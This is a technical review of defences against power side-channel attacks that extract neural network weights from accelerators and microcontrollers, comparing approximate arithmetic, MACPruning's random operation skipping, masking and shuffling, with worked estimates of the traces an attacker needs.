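Approximate arithmetic can interfere with correlation power analysis (CPA) in two ways. It can change the numbers a circuit computes so that they no longer match the attacker's predictions, and it can weaken the part of the power draw that depends on those numbers. But it does not split weights into shares, so the attacker can still analyse the trace one moment at a time.

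### Why networks tolerate errors

Engineers developed approximate hardware to save energy and time, and any protection against side channels is a by-product. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that recent image networks need tens of billions of multiply-accumulates (MACs), and that a small error in one MAC rarely changes the result. ReLU also discards errors in negative sums, as long as the hardware gets the sign right. Designers can often recover lost accuracy by retraining the network with the errors present, but retraining is slow and requires the training data.

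The energy savings are limited because external memory accounts for 30% to 80% of an accelerator system's energy use, and simpler arithmetic does not reduce that.

The most common technique is reduced precision, such as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating point. It gives little protection, because an attacker can reproduce the rounding exactly and has only 256 candidates to try for an 8-bit weight, compared with more than 4 billion for a 32-bit one. Many of the accelerators that researchers have broken already used low precision.

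### Signals that arrive late

A chip's switching power rises with the square of its supply voltage, so lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy. It also makes the transistors switch more slowly. If the clock speed stays the same, some signals no longer reach their registers in time, and the registers store unfinished results. Overclocking causes the same errors at normal voltage by giving the signals less time.

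These errors depend on the data. When an 8-bit adder adds 1 to 127, a carry has to pass through seven columns. If the clock ticks just before the last column changes, the register stores 0 instead of 128. Adding 1 to 64 produces no carry, so the sum is correct even on a much slower circuit. Long carries fail first, and they often change the top bits, which makes the errors large.

In *VPP*, Islam, Omidi and colleagues measured when such errors begin on an FPGA running image networks. They lowered its supply voltage from the normal 0.852 volts in steps of 4 millivolts. The chip worked normally down to about 0.70 volts, made occasional errors in the narrow range from there to about 0.64 volts, and stopped working below that. A chip stopped this way may be open to the static attacks that defeated masking. *Joint undervolting and overclocking power scaling approximation on FPGAs* (2022) reports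 similar thresholds in voltage and clock speed, beyond which bits flip in data transfers between a processor and an FPGA.

A lower voltage weakens the signal even when the chip makes no errors, because the current from each switching bit falls in proportion to the voltage. At 0.70 volts, the variance of the signal would be about a third lower than at 0.852 volts. If the noise stayed the same, the attacker would need roughly 1.5 times as many traces. This is a rough estimate, and the real increase could be smaller because noise from the rest of the chip would fall too.

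### Simpler adders and multipliers

An ordinary adder handles each column with a circuit called a full adder. It takes one bit from each number, A and B, and the carry C from the column to the right, and outputs a sum bit and a new carry. *Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2021) uses a much simpler version that outputs B as the sum bit and A as the new carry. The carry counts double, so the output is worth 2A + B instead of A + B + C, an error of A − C. The result is correct for four of the eight possible inputs and off by one for the other four.

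Suppose an 8-bit adder uses this circuit for its lowest four columns and has to add 100 (01100100) and 30 (00011110). It copies the lowest four bits of the result, 1110, from 30. The carry into the upper half is the fourth bit from the right of 100, which is 0. The upper half then adds 6 and 1 correctly, so the result for these inputs is always 01111110, or 126 instead of 130.

Guesmi and colleagues built a floating-point multiplier this way, replacing the part that multiplies the significant digits, which uses 81% of the power in an ordinary floating-point multiplier. They tested it on 100 million random pairs of numbers between −1 and 1. In 96% of cases, the result was larger in absolute value than the exact product.

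Other approximate multipliers keep normal adders but shorten the numbers first. Liu, Gu and colleagues describe one called DRUM in *Security in Approximate Computing and Approximate Computing for Security* (2020). DRUM keeps six bits of each number, starting from the first 1, and sets the last of the six to 1 to make up for the bits it drops. To multiply 5,965 by 346, it computes 47 × 43 = 2,021 and shifts the result ten bits to the left. This gives 2,069,504, which is 0.27% more than the exact product.

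### Errors the attacker can compute

Liu and colleagues call an approximate design deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Reduced precision and simplified adders and multipliers are deterministic, while lowering the voltage or raising the clock speed until errors appear is not.

A deterministic approximate multiplier always gives the same output for the same inputs, even when that output differs from the exact product. An attacker who knows the circuit can therefore use the approximate products to predict the running sum for each candidate weight, and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. This follows from how CPA works, but nobody appears to have tested it on an approximate neural network chip.

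A small calculation shows what the attacker might gain. Take a weight of 3, the inputs 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and a multiplier that always sets the lowest two bits of the product to 0:

| Input | Exact product | Its Hamming weight | Approximate product | Its Hamming weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| 9 | 27 | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| 11 | 33 | 2 | 32 | 1 |

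Without noise, an attacker who models the circuit correctly gets a correlation of 1 for the right weight. If the other candidates are 1, 5 and 7, the highest correlation among them is 0.61. An attacker who wrongly assumes exact arithmetic still gets 0.91 for the right weight and at most 0.21 for the others.

If the attacker's predictions have a correlation of r with the true leakage, the attack needs 1/r² times as many traces, which is a factor of only 1.2 here. The weaker signal has a larger effect. The variance of the Hamming weights falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so if the noise is unchanged and much larger than the signal, the attack needs about 3.3 times as many traces. An attacker who knows the circuit can eliminate the factor of 1.2 but not the factor of 3.3.

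Approximation can also make several weights indistinguishable. The DRUM multiplier treats every whole number from 144 to 151 as 148, so an attacker can't tell from its output which of them the chip uses. But the attacker doesn't need to know, because a copy of the network on the same kind of hardware would give identical results with any of them. On exact hardware, a weight picked from this range would be off by at most 5%.

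A simpler circuit might even leak more clearly in some places. Liu and colleagues show that the signals in an approximate 8-bit adder switch with very different probabilities from those in an exact one. Fewer gates also produce fewer glitches. Standard leakage models leave glitches out, so the attacker's predictions could fit the measurements better.

### Errors that change from run to run

Nobody can predict exactly which timing errors a chip will make in a given run, because small changes in voltage and temperature can decide whether a signal arrives in time. An attacker using correlation power analysis (CPA) doesn't need to predict them, because CPA relies on a pattern across many traces, and occasional errors only make that pattern fainter.

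If an error replaces the result with an unrelated number in a fraction e of the runs, the correlation is multiplied by 1 − e and the number of traces the attacker needs is multiplied by 1/(1 − e)². With errors in 10% of runs, the attacker needs about 1.2 times as many traces, and with errors in half of them, four times as many. A twentyfold increase would require errors in about 78% of runs, which would probably make the network useless. Smaller errors would harm the network less, but they would also disturb the attack less.

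Errors can build up in the running sum, however, because each one stays there until the neuron finishes. If 1% of steps go wrong, only 37% of sums are free of errors after 100 steps. Recovering a weight that late in the sum could take up to about 7.5 times as many traces. The figure is probably lower, since a wrong sum may still share many bits with the right one. Deterministic errors build up too, but an attacker who knows the circuit can compute them at every step.

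Timing errors are also not entirely random. Tiny manufacturing differences make some paths on a chip slower than others, so the same paths tend to fail repeatedly. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two devices with the same adder design combined the same two images at low voltage, and each produced a different pattern of errors.

Japa, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodology for Pre-Silicon optimization of Processor based PUF in Approximate Computing*, used such errors as a fingerprint to identify a chip. The fingerprints differed between chips in up to 49% of their bits, close to the ideal of 50%, and were 92% reliable between −20 °C and 70 °C. An attacker with enough time on the target chip might therefore learn which errors it tends to make and include them in the predictions. Errors learned from another chip of the same type would be less useful. These are inferences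 that no experiment has tested on a neural network.

Attackers have adapted to changes in voltage before. Many processors adjust their voltage and clock speed as they run to save energy, and some researchers had suggested that this protects encryption keys against power analysis. Chai and Kang's *A New Power Analysis Attack and a Countermeasure in Embedded Systems* presents an attack that first works out the processor's voltage and frequency and then extracts the key. The attack targeted exact arithmetic, so it did not have to handle timing errors. But an attacker could skip the first step if an accelerator stayed at one low voltage.

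### The attack on approximate processing elements

In 2020, Liu and colleagues listed side-channel analysis of approximate circuits as a potential threat, meaning that nobody had reported concrete evidence of it. Japa, Miskelly and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Security of Approximate Neural Networks against Power Side-channel Attacks*. They used CPA to extract weights from processing elements, the accelerator units that carry out MACs, under overclocking, reduced voltage and bitwise simplification of the circuit.

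The attack needed 48 traces with exact arithmetic. Every form of approximation raised that number at least fourfold, from 200 traces for a simplified circuit at 25% approximation to more than 1,024 in some settings. The signal-to-noise ratio fell rapidly as the degree of approximation rose.

Japa and colleagues also compared the techniques on a combined measure of security, power and delay. Reduced voltage scored best, and overclocking also clearly beat the simplified circuits. The ranking partly reflects what the techniques were originally designed for, because a technique scores higher for saving power or time as well as for slowing down the attacker. The measure does not include accuracy.

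The numbers are harder to interpret because, in their abstract, Japa and colleagues report no network accuracy, don't say whether they measured or simulated the traces, and describe no attacker who adapted to the approximation.

An increase of more than 20 times would be useful only if the network still classified its inputs correctly, because a chip can always hide its weights by computing nonsense. By the rough calculation above, timing errors in a single operation could cause an increase that large only if they were extremely common. If the network still worked, the increase must have had other causes as well, such as a weaker signal or errors that built up in the running sum.

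The baseline of 48 traces probably came from a simulation or a measurement with very little noise. Li and colleagues needed 20,000 traces to recover three weights from their FPGA accelerator, and Dubey and colleagues needed at least 40,000 for their unprotected binarised network. Relative increases may carry over to a real chip better than the absolute numbers do. With a twentyfold increase, Li and colleagues' attack would need 400,000 traces, which would take about a day and a half to record at the speed Dubey and colleagues achieved with BoMaNet.

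Adapting the attack to the hardware could help an attacker most against the simplified circuits. If the attacker predicted leakage by assuming exact arithmetic, and those predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with the true leakage, the mismatch alone would explain why the attack needed 200 traces instead of 48. An attacker who modelled the circuit correctly would then need only about 48. If the increase came from a weaker signal instead, knowing the circuit wouldn't help.

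If the researchers grouped the traces by the exact result, the SNR would fall even if the circuit leaked its approximate result as strongly as before. Repeating the attack with the approximate function in the predictions would help test whether the circuit leaks less. A better model would probably help the attacker less against reduced voltage and overclocking, because the attacker can't compute every error in advance.

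### Results on other attacks

Researchers have also used approximation to defend neural networks against attacks that don't rely on power measurements, such as adversarial inputs. The book chapter *Security in an Approximated World* discusses the two subjects separately, treating side channels as a threat to approximate circuits and defence against adversarial inputs as one use of approximation.

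Guesmi and colleagues built their approximate multiplier to resist adversarial inputs, which are images or other data with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give the wrong answer. An attacker typically crafts such an input on a copy of the network that uses exact arithmetic, and the approximate multiplier shifts the results enough that the input often fails to fool the network. The multiplier reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 87% on one small image network and 71.5% on a larger one, without retraining and with energy savings of up to 50%.

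This defence works by making the chip's network differ from the attacker's copy. A power attacker doesn't need a copy, because they measure the chip itself. Anyone who knows the circuit can calculate the errors from the two rules for the sum bit and the carry, although Guesmi and colleagues call them "difficult to predict or model". In their tests, an attacker with full knowledge of the approximate network could still fool it, but had to make larger changes to the image.

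VPP uses low voltage to defend against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and the random errors caused by low voltage make this difference harder to detect. Islam and colleagues report that accuracy fell by no more than 2.37 percentage points, while the FPGA used 29% to 61% less power. They assume an attacker who can query the network and see its outputs but has no information from inside it, including power traces.

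Islam and colleagues designed an attack that sends the same query repeatedly and averages the answers. It worked much better than earlier attacks, although VPP still reduced the leak about tenfold in the strictest tests. Correlation power analysis (CPA) also combines many runs, so it too can average out errors that change each time.

*Low-Power and Secure Implementation of Neural Networks by Approximation*, a dissertation from the University of Maryland, presents MIDAS, a defence that lowers the voltage of the memory holding the network until some of the stored bits become wrong. This is meant to stop model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the network's parameters. In tests based on simulated memory faults, the reconstructed data was 55% less similar to the original for shallow networks and 40% less similar for deep ones, while accuracy fell by 1.5%.

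Model inversion starts from the parameters that a power attacker is trying to steal, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard they are to extract. If the memory faults stayed the same from one inference to the next, a power attacker would recover the faulty weights. The chip uses those weights, so a copy made from them would be as accurate as the chip.

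## Does skipping operations at random protect the weights?

MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues designed for microcontrollers, removes operations, whereas arithmetic errors leave every operation at its usual place in the trace. In each inference, the chip skips a random selection of input pixels and the multiply-accumulates (MACs) that would have used them. The number of traces an attacker needs for ordinary correlation power analysis (CPA) then grows exponentially from one weight to the next. Most of this protection disappears if the attacker can tell from a trace which operations the chip skipped.

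### Dropping pixels

MACPruning protects only the first layer, because CPA can't reach the later layers without that layer's weights.

The defence also relies on networks tolerating incomplete images. When Ding and colleagues blacked out a random half of the pixels in a picture of a handwritten 6, their network still usually recognised the digit. They fine-tune the protected network on images with missing pixels so that it learns to handle them.

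Random skipping removes the operation the attacker is targeting from some of the traces. In the others, that operation may happen early, because each skipped operation makes the later ones run sooner. Skipping also changes the running sum. If the chip skips the second of three MACs, the register holds w₁x₁ + w₃x₃ instead of the sum the attacker would predict from all three inputs.

### Why later weights need more traces

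Suppose the chip keeps each pixel with a probability of 0.5, and the attacker wants the weight used in the third MAC. In half the traces, the third MAC doesn't happen. The other half divides evenly into four cases:

| First MAC | Second MAC | Position of third MAC | Fraction of all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Runs | Third | 1/8 |
| Runs | Skipped | Second | 1/8 |
| Skipped | Runs | Second | 1/8 |
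| Skipped | Skipped | First | 1/8 |

Ordinary CPA predicts one running sum at one moment, so only one of these cases helps the attacker. The signal at that moment falls to an eighth of its original strength, so its variance falls to 1/64. The noise stays the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also falls to 1/64 and the attacker needs 64 times as many traces.

The same reasoning works for any weight and any probability p of keeping a pixel. If the chip runs the j-th MAC and a particular set of k − 1 earlier ones, the probability of that sequence is pᵏ(1 − p)^(j−k). When p is at least 0.5, the most likely sequence is the one with nothing skipped, which has a probability of pʲ. When p is smaller, the most likely sequence skips everything before the target and has a probability of p(1 − p)^(j−1). In both cases the attacker's best option is p · max(p, 1 − p)^(j−1). The number of traces grows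 with the inverse square of this, by a factor of

R = p⁻² · max(p, 1 − p)^(−2(j−1)).

At p = 0.5, R is 4ʲ, so the fifth weight needs 1,024 times as many traces as it would without the defence. Ding and colleagues consider a weight safe once R reaches 1,000, because an attack that used to take 1,000 traces then takes a million. R passes 1,000 at the tenth weight when p = 0.7, and at the 33rd when p = 0.9. Keeping fewer than half the pixels generally weakens the protection of later weights, because the most likely sequence is then a long run of skipped operations. It also harms accuracy, so Ding and colleagues recommend setting p to 0.5 or more.

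A million traces is not an extreme number. Dubey and colleagues recorded twice as many in a week to test BoMaNet.

To check the formula, Ding and colleagues recorded electromagnetic traces from a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They estimated R from how much the signal from the known, correct weight had weakened at its peak, averaging 20 measurements of 100,000 traces each. The estimates closely matched the predictions. This confirms how much the defence hinders an attacker who looks at one moment and assumes one sequence, but the experiment doesn't test other attackers.

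### Keeping the important pixels

Dropping pixels at random works well for handwritten digits but reduces accuracy more on colour photographs. Ding and colleagues tested MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The unprotected network classified 93.15% of them correctly. Dropping half the pixels reduced this by about 5 percentage points, or 5.35% in relative terms.

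To limit the damage, a second version of MACPruning always keeps the most important pixels. Ding and colleagues place a map with one adjustable number per pixel in front of the finished network. Training raises the numbers of pixels that help the network classify correctly, while a penalty keeps the proportion of active pixels close to a target, q. The pixels with the highest total scores over several rounds are never skipped. In the CIFAR-10 photographs, these pixels cluster near the centre, where the subject usually is, and belong more often to the red and green channels than to the blue.

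If the chip is to keep a fraction p of all pixels on average, it keeps each of the less important ones with a probability of (p − q)/(1 − q). With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, this is 0.5. The relative loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| Pixels kept on average | No permanent pixels | 20% permanent | 40% permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.35% | 4.07% | 2.23% |
| 70% | 3.48% | 2.64% | 1.72% |
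| 80% | 2.13% | 1.96% | 1.05% |

MobileNetV2's accuracy fell by 1.72%, from 93.15% to about 91.5%. With the same settings, two larger networks, DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet, lost 2.74% and 2.87%. Because the chip drops different pixels on each run, it may also give the same photograph different labels.

Permanent pixels also weaken the defence. Their MACs appear in every trace and move only when the chip skips something before them. By the reasoning behind the formula, if the chip keeps droppable pixels half the time, an attacker needs 4ᵐ times as many traces to recover an important weight that follows m droppable ones. An important weight at the start of the calculation would have no protection. Ding and colleagues point out that the calculation starts in the upper left corner of the image, where the CIFAR-10 pixels are never important.

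### The cost in time

With these settings, MobileNetV2 ran only 0.61% slower, and GoogLeNet 2.23% slower. The first layer slows down far more. Ding and colleagues count 6 cycles for an ordinary MAC on their microcontroller, including the loop around it. Checking a random bit each time raises the average to 8.7 cycles at p = 0.7, even though the chip skips 30% of the MACs. Looking up whether a pixel is important raises it to 17.5 cycles, almost three times the original.

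Slowing the first layer hardly matters in MobileNetV2, because that layer accounts for so little of the computation, but it could matter a lot in a smaller network. BoMaNet's first layer takes about 28% of its running time. If a microcontroller ran a network with the same proportions, tripling that layer's time would make the whole inference more than 50% slower.

The version without permanent pixels needs no lookup. It can save time, but only if the chip keeps fewer than about 45% of the pixels, which lowers accuracy further.

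### An attacker who combines sequences

Of the four cases in the earlier example, two put the third MAC in second position. An attacker who could use both would find the signal in a quarter of the traces instead of an eighth, and so would need 16 times as many traces instead of 64 times as many. For later weights, many more sequences put the target in the same position, so combining them helps much more.

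Ding and colleagues calculated the most that such an attacker could gain. The probability that the j-th MAC runs in position k is

C(j − 1, k − 1) · pᵏ(1 − p)^(j−k),

where C(j − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose which k − 1 of the earlier MACs run. The probability is highest when k is ⌊pj⌋ + 1, and R is at least the inverse square of that highest value. At p = 0.5, this lower limit is close to 2π(j − 1) for large j, so it grows in proportion to the weight's position instead of exponentially:

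| Weight | R for ordinary analysis | Lower limit on R when combining sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 4 |
| 3rd | 64 | 16 |
| 5th | 1,024 | 28 |
| 10th | About 1 million | 66 |
| 160th | About 2 × 10⁹⁶ | 1,008 |
| 864th | About 10⁵²⁰ | About 5,400 |

MobileNetV2's first layer has 864 weights. The limit passes 1,000 at the 160th weight, so Ding and colleagues conclude that this attacker could steal less than a fifth of the layer. They filled in the remaining weights at random and compared the resulting network's internal representation of images with the original's. The similarity was 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical. They estimate that a useful copy needs a similarity of 0.8, which requires stealing about 70% of the weights.

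The conclusion depends heavily on the threshold of 1,000 traces. The limit grows so slowly that it is only about 3,800 at the 605th weight, where the attacker would have 70% of the layer. An attacker willing to collect four times as many traces as the threshold allows could therefore turn a useless copy into a useful one. At p = 0.9, none of the 864 weights reaches the threshold.

Ding and colleagues also count the 864 weights as one long sequence, although the weights belong to 32 filters of 27 each and the chip starts a new sum for every filter. If an attacker can tell where each sum begins, the count restarts from one for each filter, and the limit at p = 0.5 never exceeds about 170.

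Combining the sequences would be difficult, and Ding and colleagues present this attack as purely theoretical. But the calculation still assumes that the attacker can't tell which sequence produced a given trace. An attacker who could tell would discard the traces without the target and compute the correct running sum for each of the others. At p = 0.5, half the traces would be usable, so recovering any weight would take about twice as many traces as on an unprotected chip, however late the weight came in the sum.

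### Recognising skipped operations

Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues tested such an attacker in *Double Strike* (2026). They ran a small network on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller and protected its first layer with MACPruning. The layer had five neurons with 32 weights each. They tried to recover the second to eighth weights of every neuron, 35 in total, of which 25 belonged to important pixels and 10 to droppable ones. The chip skipped each droppable MAC half the time. The results with 50,000 traces were:

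| Test | Important weights found (of 25) | Droppable weights found (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24 | 10 |
| MACPruning, ordinary analysis | 3 | 0 |
| MACPruning, skipped operations recognised | 24 | 10 |

A weight counts as found only if the correct value ranked first in all five repetitions of the experiment, each with its own set of traces. Both analyses of the protected chip used the same traces, so the improvement came entirely from recognising which operations the chip had skipped. The one weight the attack missed was also missed on the unprotected chip, which suggests that something other than MACPruning protected it.

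The skipping is visible because the program handles pixels differently. It first checks whether a pixel is important. If so, it goes straight to the MAC. If not, it checks a random bit to decide whether to run the MAC or skip it. These three paths use different instructions and take different amounts of time, so each has a recognisable shape in the trace. An attacker can use these shapes to tell which pixels went into the running sum and to line up the important operations across traces.

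Ordinary analysis did worse in this test than the formula predicts. In each neuron, four of the five important weights followed just one droppable weight, so finding them should have taken about four times as many traces as on the unprotected chip. The fifth should have taken about 16 times as many. An attacker using ordinary analysis with a few hundred thousand traces might therefore have found more than three weights.

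Casalino and colleagues expected their method to recover only the important weights, because it discards the parts of the trace that belong to droppable weights. The method also recovered the droppable weights, because the processor still leaked information about each weight while it handled the next. Both droppable weights they targeted in each neuron came just before an important one. When they separated the traces, only those in which the chip had used the droppable weight revealed it. They suspect that the processor's multiply-accumulate instruction causes this delayed leak.

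The delayed leak helps an attacker less when several droppable weights come in a row. The first weight leaks into an important operation only if the chip skips all the operations in between, so each additional droppable weight doubles the number of traces needed. The attacker could instead analyse the droppable operations directly, using the half of the traces in which each one runs.

Random delays in smart cards have the same weakness. Manufacturers have long inserted them into cryptographic programs to keep traces from lining up, but researchers learned to recognise and remove them. Clavier, Coron and Dabbous wrote in *Differential Power Analysis in the Presence of Hardware Countermeasures* that protections of this general kind "do not make attacks infeasible" but increase the attacker's work. MACPruning goes further than random delays because it also changes the running sum, but recognising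 the skipped operations reveals both the timing and the sum.

### Why removing the decisions doesn't help

A programmer might try to fix the problem by removing visible decisions from the program. Casalino and colleagues describe a version in which a protected function combines the importance check with the random bit and picks one of two routines, "run" or "skip". Important MACs then look exactly like droppable ones that happen to run.

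The two routines still do different work, so the attacker can tell a skipped MAC from one that runs. Over time, the attacker can also identify the important pixels, because the chip never skips them. A droppable MAC that runs half the time has about a one in a million chance of running in 20 inferences in a row. If it runs 90% of the time, the chance falls that low after about 130 inferences. Once the attacker knows which operations are important, the rest of the analysis works as before.

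Casalino and colleagues therefore trace the weakness to the pruning itself rather than to how Ding and colleagues programmed it. They support this with an argument and a short worked example, but did not build or attack the improved version. That version would probably give some extra protection on a noisy chip, where an attacker who mistook a few skipped operations for real ones would need more traces to work out the map of important pixels.

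The chip could also run a dummy MAC in place of each skipped one and throw away the result. If the dummy looked the same as a real MAC, the attacker could no longer see which pixels the chip had dropped. But every operation would stay at its usual place in the trace, so the attacker would not have to correct for shifts in timing. The chip would also save no time by skipping. The important pixels would still contribute to every sum. Nobody appears to have measured how much protection this would leave.

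### Skipping on other chips

Some accelerators skip operations purely to save time and energy, and this also leaks information. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so when an input is zero these chips don't fetch the weight or multiply. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) used the resulting timing differences to work out which inputs were zero. This was enough to reconstruct handwritten digits, which stand out against a background of zeros, but not ordinary images.

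The effect also appears on much larger processors. In *FeatureBleed*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) measured how long Intel processors and an NVIDIA A100 graphics chip took to answer queries. The time depended on the number of zeros inside the network, which in turn depended on private data that the service had looked up. In a test on hospital records, they correctly guessed which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone about 61% of the time on the Intel processors and 70% on the A100. They used only the response time, the network's answer and non-sensitive details about the patient.

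This attack reveals private data rather than weights, and the skipping depends on the data instead of a random number. But it shows that skipping can be detected without a probe, even over a network.

Asher and colleagues estimate that turning off zero-skipping on Intel's AMX accelerator would increase the energy per operation by up to 25% and double the running time. A solution with less overhead is to hold back every answer until the longest possible inference would have finished, which added 7.24% to the response time on average. That would not protect MACPruning, because an attacker with a probe on the chip can watch each operation as it happens and doesn't need the total time.

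### How much the attack proves

Ding and colleagues did not publish their code, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the description and released it. They used the same type of processor but ran it at 7.37 MHz instead of 168 MHz, and measured its power draw instead of electromagnetic radiation. The shapes of skipped operations may be harder to recognise on a faster or noisier device. On processors that can start several instructions at once, the same code can also produce more than one shape.

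The important pixels were also chosen at random, which made five of the seven tested weights in each neuron important. In Ding and colleagues' recommended setting, only 40% of pixels are important, and the calculation starts in a corner that has none. A real attacker would therefore face a long run of droppable weights before reaching the first important one.

The attacker has to know these droppable weights to predict the running sum, which includes them whenever they aren't skipped. Casalino and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming, for each weight they attacked, that the attacker already knew all the earlier ones. They also left out each neuron's first weight, which is hard to identify on its own. In one of the five neurons, the method failed on the second weight. A real attacker would then have had to continue with several guesses or risk carrying the error through the rest of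 the sum.

They made the same assumption when they attacked the unprotected chip, so the comparison is fair. The experiment shows that recognising skipped operations cancels out the benefit of MACPruning for these 35 weights, but not that anyone can extract a complete layer from a protected chip.

In another respect, the test may understate the problem. Each weight in the tested layer was applied to only one pixel, so the droppable pixels had their own weights. MobileNetV2's first layer is convolutional, so it applies the same 27 weights of a filter across the whole image. In the centre of a photograph, where most of the important pixels are, a filter may cover only permanent pixels. The chip then computes the complete sum in every inference, and only its timing varies. This suggests that permanent pixels could make every weight in a convolutional layer easier to recover, but no experiment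 has tested it.

Recovering a whole network would take a long time even without a defence. In *Side Channels and Deep Neural Network Weights*, Casalino (2025) calculates that a network with 600,000 weights, a reasonable size for a microcontroller, would take 69 days at ten seconds per weight, excluding the time to record the traces. Casalino adds that researchers have demonstrated weight recovery only on very small networks and have rarely gone beyond the first layer. These difficulties protect a chip equally whether or not it uses MACPruning.

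## How do the two defences compare, and can they be combined?

No published study appears to have built both defences on one chip and attacked them in the same way. Separate studies give the following picture:

| | Masking | Approximate arithmetic | Random skipping (MACPruning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Proof under stated assumptions | None | Formula for an attacker who looks at one moment |
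| Traces | No first-order leak in up to 2 million | 200 to more than 1,024, up from 48 | 34 of 35 weights found with 50,000 |
| Area | 1.6 to 5.9 times | Usually smaller | No new hardware |
| Time | Up to 2.3 times in hardware, 5.6 in software | Same or shorter | 0.6% to 2.2% longer |
| Energy | 5.5 times per multiply-accumulate (MAC) | Lower | Not reported |
| Outputs | Exact with a suitable number format | Changed | Changed |
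| Adaptive attacks | Second-order attacks and heat have succeeded | Not tested | Recognising skipped operations defeats it |

The energy savings come from designs unrelated to side channels. The survey *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) reports that approximate circuits saved 69% of the energy used for image sharpening but only 20% for image compression. It also describes an accelerator running a binarised network, where roughly halving the memory voltage more than halved the system's power use, with less than 1% loss of accuracy.

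### Why the trace counts don't give a ranking

When researchers report that a design resisted a million traces, they mean that they stopped recording at a million without a successful attack. An attack might have needed slightly more traces or a billion more.

Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, in *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, tested a coprocessor whose masking the user can turn off. Their attack worked after 6,000 traces without masking and failed with 1 million when masking was on. Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it Darker*, attacked a circuit that counts bits for a binarised network. They needed 4,500 traces for the ordinary version and failed with 1 million on a protected one. Dividing the second number by the first gives each defence a score:

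| Defence | Traces without it | Traces when the test stopped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 200 | 100,000 | 500 |
| Protected bit counter | 4,500 | 1 million | 222 |
| Masked coprocessor | 6,000 | 1 million | 167 |
| Approximate arithmetic | 48 | 1,024 | 21 |

MaskedNet ranks first, although it is probably the weakest of the three designs that use masking or hiding. Its sign bit leaked after 40,000 traces, and Dubey and colleagues broke its activation function with a second-order attack after 3,700. Its score also depends on the baseline, which is the 200 traces required with the masks switched off. If the baseline were the 40,000 traces that the plain adder tree required, the ratio would be 2.5.

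The devices differ too. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correlation falls as more MACs run at once, so a parallel chip starts with some protection that a small serial one lacks.

### Checking the 127% figure

Ding and colleagues compare MACPruning's overhead of less than 3% with 127% for masking, which they take from MaskedNet. The 127% figure is correct because it matches MaskedNet's cycle counts, although MaskedNet's abstract gives a higher figure.

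The comparison is still misleading, because MaskedNet protects every layer and MACPruning protects only the first. MaskedNet also runs more slowly to save area, whereas BoMaNet and ModuloNET take at most 3.5% longer than their unmasked versions.

A fairer comparison would mask only the first layer. MACPruning almost triples that layer's running time but adds only 0.61% to MobileNetV2's total, so the layer must account for about 0.3% of the running time. The same calculation for the version of MACPruning without permanent pixels puts the layer's share at 0.6%. In Athanasiou and colleagues' tests, small convolutional networks took 2.3 and 3.3 times as long to run with masked software. If masking slowed MobileNetV2's first layer by as much, the whole inference would take about 0.4% to 1.4% longer. That is close to MACPruning's overhead, and the network would keep its accuracy.

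### Is it enough to guard the first layer?

Ding and colleagues argue that it is, because correlation power analysis (CPA) can't reach the second layer without the first layer's weights.

This kind of selective masking is easy with the coprocessor that Dubey and colleagues attached to a small processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Their test network had 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs. It took 4,997 cycles without masking and 10,150 with every layer masked. Based on the number of additions, it would take about 7,000 cycles with only the first layer masked.

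How much selective masking saves depends on the network's shape. In a network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the first layer does 99% of the additions, so leaving the other layer unmasked saves almost nothing. It doesn't reduce the area either, because the chip still needs the masked circuits.

When Dubey and colleagues left only the second hidden layer unmasked, the leakage test detected a leak during that layer, as expected. The leak may reveal the first layer's weights, but it doesn't directly reveal the second layer's, since the attacker doesn't know that layer's inputs.

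Dubey and colleagues attacked the unmasked coprocessor by setting all but eight input pixels to zero. A neuron's activation then depended on only eight unknown weights, so they could try all 256 combinations and predict the activation for each. If the first layer is masked but the second is not, the hardware recombines the shares of that activation before the second layer uses it. An attacker could therefore make the same predictions and compare them with the second layer's power draw. No experiment appears to have tested this inference. Masking the second layer as well should make the attack much harder, because each of that layer's activations depends on every neuron in the first.

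Protecting the first layer is also useless if its weights are public. Companies often use transfer learning, in which they take a published network and retrain only its last layers. An attacker can then compute the inputs to the first secret layer and begin the attack there. Dubey and colleagues suggest masking only the retrained layers in this case. MACPruning works by dropping input pixels, so it has no equivalent option.

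Switching between modes is risky because the circuit for unmasked layers could briefly add two shares together if the signal that selects masked mode arrives late. Dubey and colleagues placed registers in front of that circuit to prevent this.

### Shuffling

Some hiding methods leave the calculation intact. One is shuffling, which moves the targeted operation to a different place in each trace, as *BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) explains. The output is exact for whole numbers because the order of additions doesn't affect the sum, but reordering floating-point additions can change the rounding.

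Brosch, Probst and Sigl, in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling*, applied shuffling to a network on a microcontroller. Ding and colleagues report that it increased latency by 18%. According to Puškáč and colleagues, breaking even a small network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons was estimated to require about 47 million traces.

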